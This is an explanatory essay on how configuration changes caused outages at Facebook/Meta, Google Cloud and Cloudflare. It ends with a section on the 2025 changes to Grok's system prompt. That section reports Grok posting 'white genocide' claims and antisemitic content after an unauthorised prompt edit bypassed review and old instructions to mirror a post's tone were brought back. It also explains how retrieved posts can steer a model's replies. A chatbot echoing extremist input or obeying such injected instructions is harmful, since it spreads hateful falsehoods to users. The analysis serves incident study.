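Facebook's engineers created or updated tens of thousands of these Gatekeeper projects in 2014. The web servers checked them billions of times a second, using a significant share of the processing power of clusters with hundreds of thousands of machines. Tang and colleagues thought this worthwhile because it let engineers try out features quickly. Engineers could freely combine the few hundred existing kinds of condition without a release, but each kind was written in PHP or C++, so adding a new one required new code.

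### Quiet weekends

In *Fail at Scale*, Ben Maurer (2015), who led a team responsible for the reliability of Facebook's products, counted incidents in which a service missed an internal reliability target and set off an alert. The targets were strict, so users never noticed most of these incidents. Substantially fewer happened on weekends, although traffic was about the same all week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were the week of Christmas and the week when employees were expected to write reviews of each other's work.

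Maurer concluded that the site was more reliable when employees were too busy with other things to change it. He thought human changes accounted for a larger share of failures because Facebook's systems mostly recovered by themselves from other causes, such as broken machines, not because employees were careless.

The weekend figures are good evidence for this, because steady traffic rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The two weeks without incidents add a little more evidence. Two weeks picked at random from the 26 in a half-year would be this pair only once in 325 times. But Maurer explained the pair after seeing it, and another pair might have had an equally good explanation. The steady traffic he reported was across the days of the week, so it doesn't show whether people used Facebook normally at Christmas.

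Even if the pattern is real, it covers changes of every kind. On a quiet weekend, engineers edit fewer settings, but they also release less code and do less maintenance. They may also run fewer of the deliberate failure drills that Maurer describes elsewhere in the article. Isolating the effect of configuration would require the number of settings changes and code releases on each day, or a cause for each incident. Maurer did name rapid configuration changes as one of three common ways in which a small failure at Facebook became a widespread one. This is an informed judgement, but he gave no figures for it.

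### Five safeguards and their gaps

One of the five precautions Maurer recommended was for every team to use the same configuration system. Teams were tempted to set up their own, and checks added to the shared system would not cover those.

He also recommended a structured format. In a loose format, an engineer can misspell a setting's name or type a word where the program needs a number, and the mistake goes undetected until the program reads the file. Facebook used Thrift, in which developers declare each setting's name and type in advance, so that software can reject these mistakes before anyone uses the file. Further checks can limit the range of values, but even then a permitted value may be a bad choice that the checks can't detect.

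Staged rollout is meant for that problem, but engineers have to choose the first stage carefully. Suppose they turn on a feature for 1 per cent of users and it crashes any server that runs it. Those users' requests go to servers all over the fleet, so the crashes interrupt the other 99 per cent as well. Facebook therefore first turned a feature on for 1 per cent of users on only a few servers, and watched those servers briefly before going further.

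The fourth precaution was to keep the last good configuration. Developers tend to write programs that crash when they receive an invalid file. Maurer preferred programs that keep using the old file and alert an operator. Facebook's helper program also saved each setting on the server's own disk, where the application could still read it if all of Configerator failed. But a server stuck with old settings will miss an instruction to turn off a dangerous feature, and a program will still accept a new file that is valid but contains poorly chosen settings.

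Last, engineers should be able to revert a change quickly. The repository holds every earlier version, so restoring one is easy once somebody has found the change responsible, but finding it was harder. Facebook kept a feed of recent changes, but thousands of engineers contributed to it, and it grew too long to read during an emergency. So when a request failed, Facebook's tools also listed any recently changed settings that the request had read. Reverting a change, like restoring an old server image, doesn't repair data that programs wrote in the meantime.

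### After 2015

Changes became far more frequent. In *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, Tang (2025) reports more than 100,000 live changes a day across about 10,000 services and millions of servers. Automated tools now make many of these changes, for example to balance traffic, and Tang mentions peer review only for changes that people make by hand. To keep up, Facebook replaced its ZooKeeper-based distribution system, which had become a bottleneck, with one intended to reach millions of machines in under five seconds.

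Testing was harder to extend because, at first, an engineer had to know which services read a setting and test it on each of them. Service owners then supplied lists of the settings their services used, but the lists were laborious to compile and soon out of date. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer's post for a conference on large systems, explains how a tool called AutoCanary solved this by recording which services read each setting and running those services' tests automatically. AutoCanary came to cover more than 80 per cent of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

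More tests meant more false alarms, because a change had to pass all of them. In the post's hypothetical example, a safe change passes three slightly unreliable tests 86 per cent of the time. Adding three more tests lowers this to 23 per cent. One of the six causes most of the drop, and leaving it out raises the figure to 76 per cent. Meta finds such tests by running them on a setting that no program reads, so any failure must be a false alarm. It then skips the unreliable ones until they improve. At the time of the post, Meta knew of one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

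False alarms can also lead people to dismiss real failures. In an incident Romano described, a setting crashed every program it reached in testing. The engineer retried several times, apparently mistaking the failures for false alarms, until Meta's software compared the attempts and warned the engineer to stop, which prevented a major outage.

Meta also added a much larger trial, described in @Scale's 2024 conference post *Limiting the Blast Radius*. Meta applies a new setting to one randomly chosen region out of more than 20 and watches it for ten minutes. If the region fails, the others can take over its users. In one case an engineer set a time limit too low and broke logins throughout the test region, but the change did not reach the other regions. Meta says the regional test has prevented a major outage at least half a dozen times.

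But only about 5 per cent of configuration changes went through this test at the start of 2024, and over 15 per cent a few months later. Many of the others came from automated systems that were built before the test existed and relied on their changes taking effect everywhere at once. That year Meta had two outages serious enough to reach the press, and both began with changes that hadn't been tested enough. Its engineers do not expect to reach 100 per cent, because some security settings and changes to traffic routing can't wait ten minutes.

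A canary test can miss problems with settings that a program reads only when it starts, because the test can finish before any program has restarted and read the new value. Romano called these settings the riskiest at present and the hardest to test. For some services, Meta now restarts programs on purpose during a slower rollout that takes a couple of hours.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 every code and configuration change had to go through an automated health check. This requirement is broader than the regional test but can be much less demanding. Each service starts with default checks for problems such as crashes and high memory use, and most owners never modify them. Over one year Meta reduced these checks' false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. Two senior engineers who independently classified 500 failures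 got nearly the same result. The improvement should make engineers more willing to believe a failed check, but it doesn't measure how many bad changes passed.

KL and colleagues also describe a problem they call "drift", in which a health check stays the same while the service it monitors changes, until the check no longer measures anything useful. Martin Fowler uses the term differently, and most of Meta's configuration changes don't fit his sense either, because they leave a good record. The repository shows who changed a setting by hand and when, and the test logs are detailed enough to help in an investigation. If a graph shows trouble in one region at 10:00 and in another at 10:20, a tool called Venn can list the changes that were under test in both places at those times. This usually narrows hundreds of changes to between one and five possible causes.

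Meta could therefore usually find out what had changed. The weakness in 2024 was that most changes had skipped the regional test. Google Cloud's June 2025 outage also began with data that had skipped a staged rollout.

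## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, one change to a database crashed the same program in every region of Google Cloud, which rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many customers' requests failed for up to three hours. In a short report the next day, Google (2025) listed problems with more than 70 Cloud products, as well as with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Meet. Machines that customers were already renting kept running.

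The program, Service Control, helps decide whether to allow each request that a customer's software sends to Google Cloud. Its checks include quotas, which limit how much each customer can use. Every region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a database in that region. This account comes from Google's full incident report, included in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from a customer whose checkout pages also had trouble that day.

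### From release to recovery

On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The faulty part caused no problems during the release because it ran only if a policy triggered it, and none did. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, called code like this a land mine.

Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. The full report doesn't say who or what put it there, though the short report had called it an "invalid automated quota update". The database copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control began running the new code.

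Programs often find a piece of data through a pointer, which holds the data's location in memory. If there is no data, the pointer is null, meaning it leads nowhere. A program should check for this before following a pointer. The new code didn't, so when it tried to read a blank field, the whole program crashed.

Service Control then went into a crash loop. Large systems usually restart a crashed program automatically, which fixes many temporary faults. But each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. New servers built from the same image would have crashed too, because the bad policy was in the database.

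| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The policy enters the database and reaches every region within seconds |
| 10:49 | Official start of the outage |
| By 10:51 | Engineers are investigating |
| By 10:59 | They have found the cause |
| About 11:14 | They are ready to switch off the faulty code |
| By 11:29 | They have switched it off everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover |
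| 11:46 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 12:48 | Every region except one, us-central1, has recovered |
| 13:49 | Official end of the outage |
| 18:18 | The last affected product, a service for running AI models, recovers |

Google reported the engineers' progress in minutes, and the table counts those minutes from 10:49. The times of the first notice and the last recovery come from Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's public updates. The first notice was late because the outage also took down the system Google used to post notices. Some customers also had no warning from their own monitoring, because it ran on Google Cloud.

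Engineers had added a "red button" to turn off the new checks if they caused trouble, but finding the cause, preparing the switch and applying it everywhere still took 40 minutes. Going back to the version from before 29 May would probably have worked too, because it didn't contain the faulty code, whereas at Knight Capital the older code was the dangerous part.

### Why larger regions took longer

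When the red button took effect, many copies of Service Control restarted at about the same time, and all of them needed the regional database. In the larger regions this "herd effect", as Google called it, overloaded the database and delayed recovery even though the original fault was no longer active.

Service Control did not have randomised exponential backoff, which spreads out requests when many copies of a program restart together. If 6,000 copies restart in the same second and each requests its policies from the database, many of the requests fail and the copies all retry. If each copy instead waited for a random time of up to a minute, the database would get about 100 requests a second. Randomised exponential backoff combines this random wait with longer waits after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four.

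In us-central1, engineers had to limit how quickly new copies started and send some traffic to other databases. That region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, according to the full report. Hochstein guessed that this kind of problem is hard to find in advance because a system is rarely in the state it enters during recovery.

The failure looked less uniform from outside than in Google's account. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reported in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that Spotify kept returning errors meaning "not authorised", while identical requests to Fitbit from different parts of the world timed out, returned errors or succeeded. ThousandEyes suggested that some copies of Service Control had kept running and treated blank fields as a refusal, and that the bad data had reached regions at different times. But it could see only the responses, not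 the programs, and its second suggestion is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that the data spread within seconds.

### Two routes to the same program

Google released the program's code one region at a time, and engineers could stop the release if a region had trouble. But the program's quota data went to every region almost at once, which left no time to notice a problem in one region before it reached the others.

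*Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of Google's own *Site Reliability Workbook*, warned against this. It tells engineers to avoid "a global all-at-once push" of new configuration and applies the same principles to new data sets.

But a customer's quota applies worldwide, which was a reason to treat quotas differently. If a customer buys a higher limit at noon and Google updates one region an hour, some regions will keep rejecting requests the customer has paid for. If Google lowers a limit to stop abuse, the customer can move to a region that still has the old one. Google now says that such data must spread gradually, regardless of business need. Hochstein wondered whether a future outage would come from regions holding different versions of the data.

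### Why today's data can't test tomorrow's

The regional release did test Service Control with real requests and real policies, but only the policies that existed at the time. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose each policy has one field, `extra_limit`, and the new code has two branches:

if extra_limit is "none": allow the request

otherwise: find the number in extra_limit, and allow the request if the customer has used less than that

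On the day of the release, all 10,000 policies are set to "none". Engineers install the code in one region, then five, then twenty. Millions of requests succeed, but all of them take the first branch. Waiting another week or adding more regions would not test the second.

The next day, somebody gives one customer a limit of 500, and the second branch runs for the first time and works. The day after that, somebody saves a policy with the field left blank. The second branch tries to read a number, follows a null pointer and crashes the program. A test that ran both branches could therefore have passed. To find the fault, engineers would have had to test a blank field, which nobody intended to use.

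The release exposed the new artefact to a great many requests but to hardly any variety in the outside state. A canary test on live servers has the same limit. KL and colleagues observed that some faults at Meta appear only with "production data shapes", the forms that data takes in live use. Google's release used live data, but data with the harmful shape did not exist yet.

Engineers have better ways to prepare for data that nobody has seen. The database could reject any policy with a blank field. The program could also check for blank fields and, if it finds any, keep using the last valid policy, as Facebook's programs did with their last good settings. Neither method requires engineers to guess which policy will be wrong or when it will arrive.

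### Google's remedies

Google said a feature flag would have let it turn on the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects, and that "the issue would have been caught in staging". Hochstein asked how Google could know this, given that the fault had stayed hidden for two weeks in live use.

Whether a flag would have caught the fault depends on when the blank policy arrives. If it arrives while the checks are still off, nothing happens until engineers turn them on in the first region, where the program crashes and the engineers stop. But if engineers have already turned the checks on everywhere, one region at a time, while every policy still read "none", no stage reveals the fault, and the blank policy then crashes every region as it did on 12 June. A flag would have caught the fault only if a bad policy, or a test policy like it, had been present before the last stage. Google may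 have meant that its engineers would have created such test policies while turning on the flag, but it doesn't say so in its report.

Google nevertheless decided to require flags, off by default, for all changes to critical programs. Part of its fix for a problem caused by outside state was therefore to add more of it. In the example, the field can hold "none", a number or nothing, and adding a flag doubles these three cases to six. Old flags can also cause trouble later, as at Knight. The flags may still be worth having, because they let engineers choose when new code first runs instead of leaving the timing to whoever next edits a policy.

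Most of the other remedies made the program less sensitive to bad data or slowed its spread. Google promised better error handling and testing, randomised backoff, and a review of every system that reads globally copied data. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check stops working. This makes sense for quotas, since a failed check usually means that some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a private file. In the meantime, Google froze all changes to Service Control and stopped people from adding policies by hand.

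Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, also makes many of its repairs in configuration. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) compared changes that followed incidents there with a random sample of other changes over ten years. A disproportionate share of the changes after incidents were in a store of server configuration. This finding doesn't show whether engineers were adding, correcting or removing settings.

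### How often configuration triggers outages

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to the *Site Reliability Workbook*, lists what triggered its earlier outages, based on a sample of thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017. Program releases triggered 37 per cent of the outages and configuration changes 31 per cent. Changes in users' behaviour came next with 9 per cent, and hardware accounted for only 2 per cent.

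Configuration changes therefore triggered nearly as many outages as releases did, but the risk per change could still differ widely, because Google didn't publish how many changes of each kind it made. If a company made 1,000 releases and 10,000 configuration changes, and these caused 37 and 31 outages respectively, a release would be about twelve times as likely to cause one. Google also didn't say how serious the outages were, or which changes had gone through a staged rollout.

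The June 2025 outage is also hard to place in the table of triggers. Its trigger was a new policy, which might count as configuration or as ordinary data, but the fault came from the release of 29 May, which someone looking only at triggers would miss. Google lists underlying causes in a separate table, where software is the largest category at 41 per cent.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) classified the causes that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud gave for their outages in 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall, and by a wide margin among outages that affected several regions. Outages in a single region had a wider mix of leading causes. One would expect this pattern if companies often share settings across regions that otherwise run separately. But nearly 46 per cent of the reports gave no cause, and knowing those causes might change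 the ranking.

None of these counts compares immutable servers with servers that engineers edit in place. Google's report doesn't describe Service Control as immutable infrastructure, and the same policy would have crashed the program on either kind of server. The outage also isn't an example of displacement, because quotas differ between customers and change often, so they would have been in a database anyway. One outage can't show how often bad policies arrive or how many Google's checks had stopped before.

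Google's books contain better evidence of displacement. *Configuration Design and Best Practices* gives much the same reason as Yelp for using configuration, which is that releasing the program again takes too long. The *Introduction* to an earlier Google book, *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes companies where operations staff review every launch to try to prevent outages, and developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips". The description is general and gives no figures, but it identifies stricter control of releases as a cause that pushes developers towards changes it doesn't cover. Google's new rule will produce many more flag flips, but unlike the quota policy, its flags take effect region by region, so engineers have a chance to stop a bad one.

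## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a file that nobody had edited brought down much of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's servers, in hundreds of cities, sit between its customers' websites and their visitors to deliver pages quickly and block attacks. For about three hours, many visitors got an error page. *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, an analysis by Hicks for ThousandEyes, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published that evening by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the outage to a change in database permissions.

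### How Cloudflare scored visitors

Many visitors to a website are bots, programs that fetch pages automatically. A machine-learning model at Cloudflare gave each request a bot score from 1 (almost certainly sent by a program) to 99 (almost certainly sent by a person). Cloudflare associates scores below 30 with bots, so an online shop might set a rule that blocks any request with such a score.

The model's inputs were features, or individual traits of a request. In 2023, Cloudflare gave the example of the number of different browsers recently seen with the same attribute. If one address sends requests labeled with forty different browsers in a minute, a program is probably sending them.

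A configuration file listed the features. The proxy, the program that handles each request passing through Cloudflare, read this file and ran the model. Software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Prince called this speed critical because attackers change their tactics quickly.

### From a permission to a crash

To build the file, a program queried a database system called ClickHouse for the name and type of every column in a certain table. ClickHouse splits its data among many machines, so it held two descriptions of the table, one under a database called `default`, where users could query all the pieces together, and one under a database called `r0`, which held the pieces themselves. The query didn't specify which database's description to return. This had never mattered, because the program's account could see only the one under `default`.

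At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving accounts permission to see both databases. They wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that a badly written query from one user would not affect other users. The old query now returned columns from both databases. If the table had held two features, `browsers_seen` and `requests_sent`, the query would have returned two rows before the change and four after it, with each name appearing twice.

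The proxy had a fixed limit of 200 features and set aside memory for them in advance, which is faster than requesting it as needed. Speed mattered because Cloudflare was already handling 46 million requests a second in 2023. About 60 features were in use, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it on 18 November.

The proxy checked the number of features against the limit, and the check correctly reported an error. But the next instruction, `unwrap`, stops the program if the previous step failed. The proxy crashed, and visitors got error pages.

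The published numbers are not quite consistent. Prince wrote that the file doubled in size, but doubling about 60 features gives only about 120. Elsewhere he wrote that the rows "more than" doubled, without giving the final count. To pass 200, the list must have grown more than threefold, unless the file also contained rows beyond the 60 or so features in use.

### Why service kept recovering

Engineers were changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. The query ran every five minutes on some part of the database. If that part had the new permissions, the query produced a bad file and the network failed. Otherwise, it produced a good file and the network recovered until the next bad one.

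If the query runs on a random machine each time, and a share p of the machines have the new permissions, the chance that one of two consecutive files is good and the other bad is 2p(1 − p). This chance is 18 per cent when a tenth of the machines have changed, 50 per cent when half have, and 18 per cent again at nine-tenths. It falls to zero when all of them have changed, because every file is then bad. This matches Prince's account, in which the fluctuation stopped and the network stayed down.

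Hicks instead attributed the fluctuation to proxies that loaded new files at different times. That might explain why some servers worked while others failed, but not why the entire system recovered together. Prince also had access to the internal records.

A faulty program doesn't usually recover on its own every few minutes, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, in which many machines flooded its network with traffic. Its public status page, hosted on another company's servers, coincidentally went down at about the same time, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

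An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started investigating a minute later. They first focused on errors from Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products depend on. They were not confident that the bot file was responsible until 13:37, about two hours later, whereas Google's engineers had found the cause of their June outage within ten minutes. At 14:24 they stopped the software that made the files. They then inserted an old file by hand and restarted the proxy, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

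Changing permissions gradually is normally a safeguard, but here it made the fault harder to diagnose. If every machine had changed at 11:05, the network would have failed and stayed down, which would have looked much more like an internal error.

### Errors in one proxy, zeros in the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both received the bad file. FL2 crashed, but FL kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero.

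Zero isn't on the scale from 1 to 99. In Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a page of its documentation, it means that Cloudflare has not computed a score. But zero is also less than 30, so a simple rule treats it as a sure sign of a bot. The effect on a website therefore depended on its proxy and on how its owner had written the rule:

| Customer's rule | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | Error page | Blocks everyone, including people |
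| Block scores from 1 to 29 | Error page | Lets everyone in, including bots |
| No rule that uses the score | Error page | Works as usual |

Prince reported the first and third results for the old proxy. The second follows from the arithmetic, although he doesn't mention any customer affected by it.

Cloudflare's main graph of the outage counted error responses from its servers. A website on the old proxy that turned away all its visitors would not have added to that count, because the proxy was applying the customer's rule. The owner might have noticed a fall in sales, but a successful defence against bots also reduces traffic. In the second row, even that clue is missing. Cloudflare's email filter failed in a similar way that day. It lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations and kept delivering mail, but caught less spam.

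A silent failure is harder to notice than a crash, but it can do less harm. At 13:05 engineers switched Workers KV and the login service Access back to an older version of the proxy. That version had the same fault, but its effects were smaller, and errors fell. We can't tell from this outage how long the zeros would have gone unnoticed without the crashes, which had already alerted everyone.

### A change two steps away

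In the earlier cases, the harmful outside state was a single value or record, such as Google's blank policy. Here, one program wrote the file that another program read, which needs a second line of notation:

behaviour = f(proxy, feature file, request)

feature file = g(database, permissions)

Here g is the program that built the file. The engineers changed the permissions, which changed the file and therefore the proxy's behaviour, but they had not altered the proxy or g. Anyone who searched the file's history for a suspicious edit would have found only an automatic update, like the one five minutes earlier.

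The program that built the file worked correctly only if the query described each column once, and the proxy worked only if the list stayed under 200. Both conditions had always held. Engineers who reviewed the permission change would have had to know about the first condition to see the danger. Monitoring the database would not have revealed the problem, because the query's new results were accurate. A record of which services read each setting, like Meta's, would have connected the proxy only to its file. Someone would also have had to trace the file to the query, and the query to the permissions.

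The permission change was not drift in Martin Fowler's sense, because the engineers had planned it and knew when they had made it. The file's existence is better evidence of displacement like that at Yelp. Cloudflare released new software several times a day but sent the features separately so they could reach its servers faster. Prince's explanation does not depend on whether the servers were immutable.

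### Stricter checks and a second outage

Prince's first remedy was for Cloudflare to check the files it generates as strictly as input from users. Programmers expect users to submit oversized or malformed data, but they often trust files from their own company's software. Prince also promised more kill switches, a review of how each part of the proxy fails, and limits on error reporting, which had used so much processing power during the outage that it slowed the network.

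A strict check would have to do more than count rows. The new proxy already counted them but had no sensible response when the count was too high. If the file had grown only to 120 rows, it would have passed, and the model would have received a list full of duplicates, with unknown effects on the scores. A check for repeated names would have caught both the oversized file and the smaller one.

The next day, jmason.ie's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) agreed with a colleague's criticism that the remedies did not include releasing configuration slowly, like any other software, and events soon confirmed the criticism.

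On 5 December, engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They gradually released a change that let the proxy inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers, they turned it off with a kill switch, and that change reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explained that nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. The old proxy skipped the rule, as intended, but then failed when it looked for the rule's missing results. About 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

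This time the old proxy failed and the new one kept working. The new proxy's programming language prevents the kind of mistake that caused this failure, but it did not prevent the mistake that caused the November outage.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that configuration changes had skipped the staged release used for new versions of the proxy. Each new version went first to Cloudflare's employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system automatically reversed it if something went wrong. Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes the same way, and conceded that changing the whole network almost instantly was "rarely necessary".

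### The repairs

One of the repairs caused another outage. Some customers use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand on request. Engineers wrote an automatic task to replace this risky manual work. The task was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion, but it left the filter blank (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The server ignored the blank filter and returned every customer's addresses, and the task started deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Restoring them all took until late that evening.

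Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) noted that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. The tests had covered a customer removing an address, but not a program removing one without a customer's request. The program worked through its list gradually, which limited the damage.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), posted on 1 May, announced that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if monitoring detects trouble. It can handle both a data file like November's and a switch like December's. Engineers must also follow written rules, which AI tools check during code review. One rule requires each service to confirm that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before it uses their data. This rule comes closest to addressing a change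 two steps away, although somebody still has to define the expected state.

Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible for a crash, which any error monitor would detect. To detect a proxy that was scoring everyone zero without producing errors, Cloudflare would have to monitor the scores too.

Staged release also gives up some of the speed that was the reason for using the file. If a file takes 30 minutes to reach every server and software builds a new one every five minutes, about six versions will be in use at once. Cloudflare doesn't say how long a feature file now takes to roll out.

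If the proxy can't read a new file, it now keeps the old one, as Facebook's programs did. If there is no old file, it fails open and lets traffic through. Both are much better than an outage, but they make the failure harder to notice. Scores based on an old file gradually become less useful against new bots. Whether failing open works depends on what the customer's rules receive instead of a score. If they receive a zero, a rule that blocks scores below 30 will block everyone, as it did in November. Cloudflare's December plan was to let requests pass "without scoring" and to log the error, so engineers would have a record of it.

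### Whether the model was fixed

The November case doesn't establish that a fixed model behaved differently because of the file. Prince describes the file as input to the model but doesn't say whether the model's weights stayed the same. Cloudflare later described the faulty change as an automatic update to the "classifier", which could mean the model, the file or both. Only the proxy clearly stayed the same between releases.

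The weights seem to have usually stayed fixed for a while. According to Cloudflare's documentation, its bot-detection models come in separate releases, and customers can choose whether to move to each new one automatically. Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* contrasts the company's new bot detector, which retrains continuously on live traffic, with a model that ships "as a fixed version". Cloudflare launched the new detector on 31 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026).

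Cloudflare has therefore moved some of the change back into the model, which is the opposite of displacement. In November, engineers ended the outage by restoring an old file. If a retrained model starts scoring people as bots, they may have to restore old weights too.

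## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Much of a chatbot's outside state is written in ordinary sentences, so its operator can change how it behaves by editing them. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed such text for offensive replies from its chatbot Grok, which answers people on Musk's social network X.

### How instructions reach a model

A language model receives a single piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The operator's software assembles the text for every reply. It usually puts the system prompt first, then anything it has retrieved, such as the posts in the thread where somebody mentioned Grok, and then the user's question. The software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

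Suppose a user asks whether a city should build a stadium. If the system prompt is "Give both sides", the answer might have a 50 per cent chance of starting with "Supporters" and a 1 per cent chance of starting with "No". If the operator changes the prompt to "Take a side", the chance of "No" might rise to 40 per cent. The words after "No" have to follow from it, so the whole answer changes.

The weights are the same in both cases, and the new prompt takes effect as soon as the software starts using it.

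Retrieved posts affect the answer in the same way, because the model receives them in the same text as the system prompt. Developers train models to follow the system prompt and treat everything else as material to work on, but models don't always keep the two separate, and a badly chosen instruction can make this worse. A racist post should produce only a summary if the instruction is "Summarise the post", but it may produce a racist reply if the instruction is "Match the tone of the post". An operator who tested the second instruction only on polite posts would not see this problem.

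### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising "white genocide", the baseless claim that white South Africans are victims of an organised extermination, in replies to unrelated questions. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then ranted about South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). A baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics got a similar reply. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that the episode lasted a few hours.

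xAI explained late the next day that somebody had modified the Grok bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the wording or name the employee. It had already reversed the change, and it admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

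Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three corrections the company promised. The company would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing prompts without a review. A team would also watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

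xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, a co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change.

The May explanation is plausible. Grok returned to one topic in unrelated conversations, and the behaviour started and stopped within a day, as one would expect if somebody added an instruction and then removed it. xAI could say when the change happened, so some record of it existed, but nobody had reviewed it. The review process had evidently depended on employees choosing to go through it.

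Even so, outsiders could not tell how much of Grok's behavior the change explained. Grok also questioned the accepted Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether this was connected to the same change.

### Sixteen hours in July

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that his team has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Weekend of 5–6 July | xAI adds an instruction about "politically incorrect" claims to its published prompt |
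| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific | An update to code upstream of the bot goes live |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic comments and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI deletes the weekend's instruction and freezes the bot's account on X |
| Wednesday 9 July | xAI introduces a new model, Grok 4 |
| Saturday 12 July | xAI apologises and blames the upstream update |

Journalists first blamed the instruction from the weekend, because they could read it on GitHub. The instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

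xAI's explanation was different. It said the upstream update had accidentally brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that it no longer intended to use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which puts its end at about 3 pm in California, or early evening in New York. Like Power Peg at Knight Capital, the harmful material was a leftover that a later change had reactivated.

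Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quoted three of the old instructions. The first was to tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to write replies that sounded human. xAI said these instructions made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Musk had said the bot was "too compliant to user prompts".

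xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around it and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

### Testing xAI's explanation

xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This could mean that the weights had not changed, or that they had nothing to do with what happened, and the first could be true without the second. A model trained on different text might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was unsurprised by the output, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concluded that both Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part.

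It is harder to tell whether the weights had changed. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected that xAI had started using Grok 4 before announcing it. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she predicted that fixing Grok would probably require retraining and that prompt changes would be "Band-Aids". xAI's first statement, on the Tuesday, also mentioned training and updating the model. But the company wrote it within hours, possibly before anyone had investigated, and people often say "model" when they mean the whole product.

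To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to run each set of weights with each set of instructions, on the same posts:

| | Earlier instructions | Instructions of 7–8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | Grok as users knew it | Offensive replies, if xAI is right |
| Grok 4's weights | Offensive replies, if the new model alone was at fault | Offensive replies, if Ringer is right |

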